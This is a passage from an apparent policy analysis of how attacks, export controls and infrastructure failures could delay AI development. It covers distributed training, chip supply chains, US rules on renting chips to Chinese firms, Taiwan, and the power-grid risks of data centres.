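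DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the traffic instead. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without consulting the others. Then the sites compare how far their copies have moved:

Δ = average of (θ₀ − θₘ)

where θ₀ is the set of weights they all started from and θₘ is what site m has now. A second calculation uses Δ to update the shared model, and all the sites start again from the result. The simplest version just averages the copies, but DiLoCo also carries forward some of the direction of earlier updates, which gives a much better model.

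Its inventors found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Later versions also round the numbers they send, and send different parts of the model at different times so that the chips can keep working during the transfer.

In an invented example, a model has a trillion weights, each training step takes five seconds, and the link between sites carries 5 gigabits a second. At 16 bits per weight, one full exchange takes 53 minutes, which is far too slow if the sites need one every step. At 4 bits per weight, an exchange takes 13 minutes, and if the sites exchange only every 500 steps, they have 42 minutes to finish it.

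The saving comes with a weaker model. According to Epoch AI's reading of later research, going from one site to eight has roughly the same effect as cutting the model's training compute by a third. A developer can compensate by training longer, but may not want to in a race.

Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets training continue without waiting for every site. A central program collects updates until enough sites have reported, then continues without the rest. A site that has been offline gets the current model when it returns. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run that could drop broken equipment spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for a run divided into 16 independent groups.

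The same idea has worked on real machines, on a smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In separate tests, engineers cut off whole groups of chips and training continued. The finished models scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

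This is good evidence that a run can survive the loss of a site, but a model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards. The simulation also assumed scattered faults that engineers could repair, whereas an attack might take a quarter of the chips offline for half a year. All the sites depend on the central program, so an attacker might target that instead.

### What companies do now

Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google didn't disclose how many there were or how far apart. The company trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings near one another, which would protect the run better from a fire than from a military attack. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

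In November 2025 Microsoft announced a link between large AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The two sites may not always work on the same set of weights, however. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says training now includes several kinds of work, such as generating artificial data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

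Some of that work is much easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, distant machines can generate the attempts using a version of the model that is a few steps old, then send them to a central site that updates the weights. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights, so an attacker who destroyed one of the contributing sites would have slowed the project without stopping it.

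Even without the threat of attack, companies have a reason to spread their compute across several sites, because they can't always get enough electricity in one place. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, recommend that Europe prepare for multi-site training partly because power companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single very large one. They say that, until recently, developers had to put the compute for the most advanced models in one place.

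Companies still prefer big campuses. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A single campus is simpler to run and can handle any future training method, including one that needs more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can power and to link them only when they need more capacity.

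People often call two kinds of project decentralised. In the first, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "distributed", one organisation coordinates a training run across distant sites. In the second, volunteers and small firms pool their machines over the internet. At the end of 2025, the largest runs of this second kind had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. A government worried about a rival superpower would be dealing with the first kind.

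### How long an attack would delay a run

Suppose a training run has 40 days of work left at full capacity. If an attack destroys its only site and the developer takes 180 days to replace it, the run finishes 180 days late. If the developer has instead spread the same capacity over four equal sites and the attack destroys one, the other three finish the work at three-quarters speed in 53 days, about 13 days late.

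More generally, if the run has W days of work left, and an attacker destroys k of its n sites for R days, then

delay = min(W × k/(n − k), R × k/n)

The first term applies if the surviving sites finish before the replacement arrives, and the second if they don't. If the attacker destroys every site, the delay is R. Work lost since the last checkpoint increases W. The last column of the table assumes the whole run has to repeat half a day of work.

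| Sites destroyed | Delay with no lost work | Delay with half a day lost |
|---|---|---|
| The only site | 180 days | 180.5 days |
| 1 of 4 | 13 days | 14 days |
| 2 of 4 | 40 days | 41 days |
| 3 of 4 | 120 days | 122 days |
| 4 of 4 | 180 days | 180.5 days |

An attacker would have to destroy all four sites to cause Delaney's six-month delay. Even at the start of a very long run, losing one site for 180 days would delay the run by at most 45 days, not counting repeated work. Repeated work adds little to the delay if the developer has stored checkpoints in more than one place. But if a single-site run had been going for 60 days and its only checkpoints were in the destroyed building, the developer would lose those 60 days as well, for a total delay of 240 days.

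These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that each surviving site has the power and memory to train the model, and that the model learns just as well with a quarter of the chips missing. It also assumes that the attacker does not return and that the sites do not share a control system that would fail when the first site does. With the conventional method, engineers would also have to reorganise the run before it could continue, which might take from minutes to days.

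The single-site figure may be too pessimistic. Large developers use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, and they could move some of it to the interrupted run, as German factories saved scarce ball bearings for weapons. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres in late 2025 each held less than 2% of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. If the developer could assemble a replacement cluster in 30 days, the attack would delay the run by 30 days, though the developer's experiments would suffer and its next model might come later.

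Spreading a training run across several sites also slows it down, even if nobody attacks. With Epoch AI's worst-case slowdown of 5%, a 100-day run takes five days longer. In the example, four sites save about 167 days if an attack destroys one. On time alone, the extra sites are worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 3%. This calculation overstates the benefit of four sites if the attacker can hit several as easily as one.

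Automated AI research, the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, might be even harder to stop. Thousands of AI systems would design experiments and test their ideas in many smaller training runs, and few of these systems or runs would have to share a building. Losing a quarter of the chips might slow the research by roughly a quarter. A saboteur would need to keep attacking many sites or find something they all depend on.

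### Vulnerable by design, or hardened

MAIM is less effective when developers protect their training well, so its proponents ask states to limit such protection. They recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's list of policies for MAIM's supporters even includes forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then monitor a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks, so they would have less reason to use missiles.

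His list for people who would rather see the United States race ahead is nearly the opposite, including hardened data centres, investment in multi-site training and a credible promise of severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney discuss a similar policy that would also hide the state of American AI from rivals. They concede that this is risky, but say it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines.

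Mazarr wants strong protection for AI projects without a race for dominance. Under his plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, defend and duplicate its own so that an attack would be unlikely to work. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry and would put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

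The comparison with nuclear forces supports Mazarr only up to a point. A missile in a protected silo can deter an attack without anyone using it, but a protected AI project keeps advancing, and that progress frightens the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja have a serious argument, since a rival that can neither see a project nor interrupt it may assume the worst.

But their reply doesn't resolve a practical problem with deliberately weak security. A company can't leave its systems open to one foreign government and closed to everyone else. The weaknesses that would let China disrupt an American training run could also help a criminal gang or a third country steal the model. Many of the same buildings also serve hospitals and banks, which aren't part of the race and have good reason to want protection.

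Building at remote sites is easier to justify, because it spares civilians whether or not the buildings are hardened. Inspections might also reassure a rival, with less risk than leaving sites exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja favour inspections too, but think states will accept them only under the threat of sabotage.

Governments may find the vulnerability hard to preserve in any case. Google developed its new training method partly because chips keep breaking, and limited power at any one site gives companies a reason to link several. Both changes make a training run harder to stop, even if nobody intends to defy a rival. If an American company spread its training over ten states, Chinese analysts would have to decide whether it was short of electricity or preparing to ignore their threats. If they suspected it was preparing to ignore them, they would have a reason to act before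 the new sites were ready.

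## Cutting off the supply of chips

A developer that spreads its training over several sites can survive losing one of them, but every site needs chips from the same few companies. An adversary with an economic aim could stop the chip deliveries instead of attacking the data centres. The United States has used export licences to do this to China since 2022, and the results so far give some idea of how much damage a cutoff can do.

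### How few suppliers there are

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, feeds it data. One company usually designs the chip, a second makes the logic die, a third makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the parts.

Nvidia dominates AI chip design. Epoch AI estimates that it sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, while Huawei, China's leading designer, produced 800,000. Epoch also assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia and most of its Western competitors, and does much of the packaging. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 70% in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM outside China. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest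 circuits.

Concentration alone is weak evidence that an industry is vulnerable to attack, as the raids on Schweinfurt showed. But a chip factory would take three to five years to rebuild, compared with about a year for Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how this kind of concentration gives some governments power over others. Networks of trade, finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the article calls the panopticon effect, or deny access to it, which the article calls the chokepoint effect. One of the main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

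A government can cut off supplies from a hub outside its own territory. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over their sale because the factories there depend on American software and equipment. Iran has no such authority over anything the cloud companies need, which may be one reason it used drones.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the American chip controls are really about AI, which needs enormous numbers of chips.

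### The rule on rented chips

When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, those companies rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the importers of advanced American chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not subject to those controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

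A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended that arrangement. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing capacity. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, if their owner later rents them to such a company. Operators that already had Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the American government's current term for AI.)

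Suppliers are also expected to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre won't provide the information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. The United States therefore learns who is renting chips as well as deciding who may rent them, which combines Farrell and Newman's two effects.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Earlier controls could not take away chips that Chinese companies had already installed in China, but the owner of a rented chip can end the contract. Renting had therefore left a large part of Chinese developers' capacity exposed to a decision by the US government.

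The rule's effect is uncertain. It exempts systems that only recommend content, which could become a large loophole because TikTok's owner is probably the biggest customer in the Malaysian data centres. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. BIS will decide each application individually, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

ChinaTalk's model suggests that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's most useful compute would be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five to six months further behind. These figures measure the lag in computing capacity, and the lag in AI models is likely to be smaller.

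A rough calculation shows why. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not copy from American models. Suppose that every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months. Losing a third of its compute would multiply China's disadvantage by 1.5, so the extra lead would be

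13 × log(1.5) / log(16) ≈ 1.9 months

The assumption is crude, and a company that lost all its compute would suffer far more than one that lost a third. But it explains how a country can lose a lot of chips and fall only slightly further behind.

### Moonshot's next model

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of the company who says Moonshot expects the time between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That person thought K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

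This is an unnamed source's worst-case forecast, and Moonshot has not yet lost everything. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Another developer, Z.ai, had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made their models harder to copy. The new rule had barely taken effect, so it explains little of that delay, though it may well lengthen it.

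Large companies have more protection than small ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Small developers such as Moonshot need regular releases to attract investors, so a delay that would only inconvenience Tencent could put one of them out of business.

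### Can Huawei fill the gap?

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images, company documents and chip sales to estimate the capacity of Huawei's main AI site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it is about 7% of the size of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

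The comparison exaggerates the national gap a little, because Chinese compute is spread over many sites. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents suitable for advanced training, of which Horinger would be 2%. But Huawei doesn't have enough chips to build many more such sites. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected 23 million H100-equivalents.

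Memory limits Huawei most. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it. The stockpile delayed a shortage, as German stocks of bearings did, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to get, and Huawei designed those chips for a stage of inference where memory speed matters less. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

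Even so, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. In an earlier attempt, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If the new model works, it will show that Huawei's chips are good enough for the hardest jobs, but not that there are enough of them.

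The bank UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The number of chips matters more than this share for judging China's independence, because the share would also rise if imports collapsed and Chinese production stood still.

### Copying from stronger models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026), but American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own design changes.

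According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of the 13-month lead that America would otherwise have from its chips. If so, distillation has been a remarkably good substitute for chips. But Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he thinks it does not fully explain the quality of Chinese models. Distillation also doesn't supply the chips needed to run the finished model for customers.

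### How far Olson was right

Chinese developers have found substitutes and saved scarce chips for their most important work, as Olson's argument predicts. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of the documents its chatbot will read, reportedly to free compute for training. Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. After several years of controls, China's best models are only about half a year behind America's.

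His argument applies less well to the race for the best model than to German weapons production. A tank needs a certain number of bearings, and spare ones don't make it a better tank. A developer can nearly always use more compute to improve its model, so a shortage limits its progress even after it has cut every unimportant use. A shortage matters much less to an army that wants a decent model to sort its photographs. China can presumably meet that sort of need many times over with the chips it has, so American controls would be a poor way to prevent such uses.

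The bigger difficulty is that Chinese developers relied on substitutes the United States could interfere with. Instead of buying American chips, they rented them, and they also used foreign memory and the outputs of American models. By late 2026 the United States or its companies were interfering with all three. The Allies could not interfere in the same way with plain bearings, a substitute that German factories could make for themselves.

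In the long run, the controls may produce such a substitute. Chan told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, and under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia makes now. The controls seem likely to keep working for several years, which is long enough to matter if the most important advances in AI come soon.

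### Installed chips and new ones

An attack on chip production reduces only the supply of new chips. The chips that developers have already installed keep working and stay useful for years. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Nvidia's previous generation of chips, according to the Institute for Progress.

Suppose that a developer's capacity normally triples every year, which is about how fast OpenAI's grew between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose also that its suppliers have already sold it enough chips for four months of growth when every factory stops. After t months without production, for t above four, it has

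share of planned capacity = 3^(−(t − 4)/12)

| Months since production stopped | Capacity compared with the first day | Share of planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110% | 100% |
| 3 | 132% | 100% |
| 6 | 144% | 83% |
| 12 | 144% | 48% |
| 24 | 144% | 16% |

In a war that lasts three months, the developer has more compute at the end than it had at the beginning. An army using its models would notice nothing. After two years the same developer has less than a sixth of the compute it was counting on, and it may still be waiting for a new factory. The chip supply is therefore a poor target in a short war and a very good one in a long rivalry. (The calculation ignores chips that break, and assumes that nobody finds another supplier.)

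The developer would still be in business after two years, because its models would still run. But it would have to choose between serving customers and training new models. Any company that had borrowed because it expected rapid growth would be in trouble much earlier.

Attacks on installed chips and on the supply of new ones make each other worse, as Yandex found when it had to replace equipment under sanctions. If an attacker stopped chip production and then destroyed installed chips, each strike would have a lasting effect because the victim couldn't simply order replacements. The attacker would need to destroy installed chips only if it wanted quick results.

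### A war over Taiwan

China might invade or blockade Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and chip production would probably stop anyway, because the factories need foreign engineers and imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, so China could not expect to capture a working industry.

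The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. They estimated that losing Taiwan's production for a year would cost electronics companies about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing it permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion in the first year, about a tenth of world output, including the effects on trade and financial markets. It estimated that a blockade would cost about half as much.

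Neither study reflects the growth of AI since it was published. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, each month without its Taiwanese suppliers could reduce the world's supply by up to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces the danger. In 2025 it said about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. But the first Nvidia chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and a second factory helps little in an emergency if packaging has no second site.

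If Taiwan's chip production shut down, American developers would lose more new chips than Chinese developers would, because Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. But at its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 26 years to match one year of Nvidia's output, and the chips Nvidia had already delivered would keep working. China would gain ground only if Huawei's production grew several times over while Taiwan's remained shut, which is possible by 2030 but not in the first year of a war.

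### Helium and the Gulf war

A chip factory can also stop because a material runs out. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during production, and before the 2026 war Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar ships the helium through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so customers can't build up large reserves of it the way Chinese firms stockpiled memory chips.

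The war doesn't seem to have stopped the growth of AI chip production. Epoch AI still estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, 31% more than it sold in 2025. The estimate comes from a model of memory supply rather than a count of finished chips, so it could miss a modest loss. The kind of adjustment Olson described may have helped prevent a larger one. Helium has many less valuable uses, so chipmakers can outbid other buyers, such as firms that fill balloons, and the United States is another large producer.

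### The attacker's own losses

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 16.7% in the first year and America's by 6.7%. China uses Taiwanese chips in its phones, cars and exports, so a war would damage its own industry as well as America's. That gives China a strong reason for restraint, though governments have started ruinous wars before when they cared enough about the territory.

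American controls weaken that restraint slightly, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if Taiwan stops making them. After the November rule, which also tightened the checks on manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk. The phone chips will probably get approval eventually.

Export controls also hurt the United States. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, and data centres in Asia now have more capacity than customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. These losses are bearable while other buyers are queuing for chips. Retaliation is more worrying. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. It suspended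 them within weeks as part of a trade truce, but it had shown that it also controls a supply other countries need.

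## Electricity, cooling and cables

Losing electricity stops a data centre as soon as its backup runs out, whereas losing the supply of new chips hurts a developer slowly. An attacker might therefore target power, cooling or cables rather than the building itself, as some steps on the MAIM ladder would. This makes most sense when the building is hard to reach, when several buildings share one supply, or when the attacker wants to hurt many people besides the data centre's owner. It makes less sense when the aim is to stop one particular AI system, because data centre owners have spent decades preparing for power cuts.

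### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre on high-voltage lines, which lose less energy over long distances. Large transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones near the building lower it again before the current goes to the racks.

An uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, takes over at once if the voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the American grid, describes these systems in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The batteries need only cover a short disturbance or keep the machines running until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning wheel, which generates power while a diesel engine starts. The durations below are typical, but individual sites vary a good deal.

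| Backup | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel | The start of a diesel engine | Seconds |
| Batteries | A short disturbance, or the start of the generators | Minutes |
| Tank of chilled water | Cooling while the chillers restart | Minutes |
| Diesel generators | The whole site | One to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |

Fuel deliveries are a serious problem for large AI data centres. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running on diesel needs about 650,000 litres a day, or around 22 road tankers. In a regional blackout, hospitals and water companies would want the same tankers.

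Cooling needs power too, and the densest racks can overheat within minutes if it stops, so owners often connect the pumps to the backup batteries. Cooling can also fail while the power is on. At Yandex, the cooling air reportedly carried smoke into the racks. A site that loses a quarter of its chillers can stay open by switching off some machines, and on a cold day it may not need to switch any off.

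Some new AI sites leave out much of this backup. Microsoft describes omitting generators and batteries for AI chips where the grid is very reliable, which saves money and construction time. A supply that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and a training run can restart from its last checkpoint. This is a sensible trade if power cuts are rare accidents, but the 99.99% figure doesn't predict how reliable the grid would be in a war.

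### Replacing a large transformer

If D is the length of an interruption and B is how long the backup lasts, then

time without service = max(0, D − B)

A site with 48 hours of fuel and no deliveries can run through a two-hour power cut, but loses one day of operation in a three-day cut. If an attack destroys the transformers and the owner has to order new ones, 48 hours of fuel makes almost no difference.

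Buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021 and 120 weeks on average in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's survey from the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid, as reported in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, puts the usual wait at over two years and the wait for some specialised units at three to four. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

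Patrick Tarver, who brokers transformers, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers, but he earns a commission of 12% to 15%, so he has an interest in persuading them to try others. Even if he is right, a year is a long time for a data centre to wait. Manufacturers are building several new American factories, but the largest will not be ready until 2028.

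The outage could last at most as long as the wait for a new transformer, and the owner can usually shorten it or reduce its effect. A hypothetical site needs 300 megawatts and has four transformers that can each carry 100. It can lose one and still run at full load. If it loses two, it has 200 megawatts, enough for two-thirds of its work, and can cut experiments before customer services. The owner might also move a transformer from a less important site, or a government might put the owner at the front of the queue, as Germany did for the bearing plants at Schweinfurt.

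### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in northern Virginia, which has unusually many data centres. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect it, and each attempt made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second. The grid's protection worked correctly, but demand still fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and NERC found that the entire drop came from data centres.

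The data centres' own controls, not the grid company, had disconnected them and switched them to backup power to protect the machines. At many sites, the controls counted several dips and then kept the site on backup until someone switched it back by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, though the data centres' customers probably noticed nothing.

Grid operators had always planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand. Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. When a lot of demand disappears, generators speed up and the frequency of the current rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators can turn generators down, but POWER Magazine points out that some may already be running at their minimum.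 If either frequency or voltage goes too high, it can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect.

In 2024 grid frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and settled within about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level. NERC considered neither dangerous, although operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, a mechanical failure on one line led data centres to drop 2,970 megawatts of demand. The voltage then rose, and more data centres dropped another 1,099 megawatts in response. PJM measured a net fall of about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its total demand. Its operators restored the balance in nine minutes. The second drop is worrying because it means that data centres protecting themselves can cause others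 to drop their demand too.

PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. If the same share of that 40 gigawatts disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15 gigawatts of demand in moments. This projection is crude, since the new sites will not all be in one part of Virginia, but it explains why grid operators are acting urgently.

AI training also strains the grid during normal operation. The chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand swings. Microsoft reports three ways to smooth these swings: giving idle chips extra work, making chips limit their own power use, and storing energy on site.

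### What NERC has required since

NERC first responded with advice. It issued recommendations in September 2025 and a stronger alert in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". NERC asked grid companies to find out how each data centre would behave during a disturbance, study how much demand could vanish at once, test new sites, install recorders and set up direct communications with the sites. The companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress, but NERC could not punish them for failing to act. Data centres had no duties because NERC did not regulate them.

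Six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The order also makes it possible for NERC to register data centres and hold them directly accountable, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. As written in October, the standards would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

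This first set of standards leaves out the most important requirement, that data centres stay connected through brief dips. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement, known as ride-through, in 2027. PJM (2026) proposed its own rules to FERC on 16 November. They would require ride-through from new sites of 50 megawatts or more starting in January 2027, and from existing ones within a year.

The change seems achievable. Many battery systems already return a site to the grid within moments of a dip, and PJM has faced this problem before, when wind and solar farms disconnected too readily. But until FERC approves the rules and owners comply, a fault near a cluster of data centres could still spread well beyond the original line, whether a worn part or an attacker caused it.

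### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Ukraine's grid operators have faced repeated attacks, rather than a single line fault like the one in Virginia. Russia began large-scale attacks on the grid in October 2022 and at first concentrated on the substations that move power around the country. On 23 November 2022, missiles caused the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control to disconnect and left most of the country without power. Engineers reconnected the plants within days. The International Energy Agency later estimated that, over 2022 and 2023, Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and damaged about half of its large substations. Yet by April 2023 Ukraine was exporting electricity again.

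Ukraine kept its grid running largely by rationing power. The grid companies cut off districts in turn and tried to spare hospitals and water pumps. Crews used spare equipment and transformers that foreign governments donated, and they built walls and concrete shelters around the most valuable units. Ukraine had also connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022, so it could import power when its own plants failed.

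In the spring of 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power stations. By the government's count, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in a few months, half of its peak demand the previous winter. Crews can often route power around a damaged substation, but rerouting can't replace lost generation. Blackouts lasted through the summer, and in January 2026 the government declared an energy emergency. Repeated Allied attacks on the Leuna synthetic fuel plant in the Second World War had a similar result.

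Ukraine has still kept its government and army running for more than four years, so even a long campaign against a grid does not switch off a country's essential computing. But mobile phone masts often failed after several hours, when their batteries ran out, so people can lose phone access to a data centre that still has plenty of diesel for its generators.

A government that had to ration electricity would probably disconnect large AI training campuses early and keep supplying a small site that runs models for the army. A one-gigawatt training campus uses as much power as a large city, and shutting it down leaves no one without heating. An attacker could therefore stop a rival's training without hitting any data centres, but only by damaging the grid badly enough to force rationing.

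### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid this choice by building its own power station next to the data centre. The site then doesn't depend on distant substations or have to wait years for a grid connection, but it does need a steady supply of fuel. A one-gigawatt gas plant burns roughly 4 to 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, far too much to store in tanks on the site, so it depends on a pipeline.

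Gas and electricity can also fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that produced and moved natural gas. The gas shortage then shut down more power stations, worsening the cuts. A developer that counts the grid and a gas plant as independent supplies may overlook a common cause that could disable both. Adversaries also attack fuel supplies directly. Russian strikes in February 2025 knocked out roughly 40% of Ukraine's gas production, and a larger wave followed in October.

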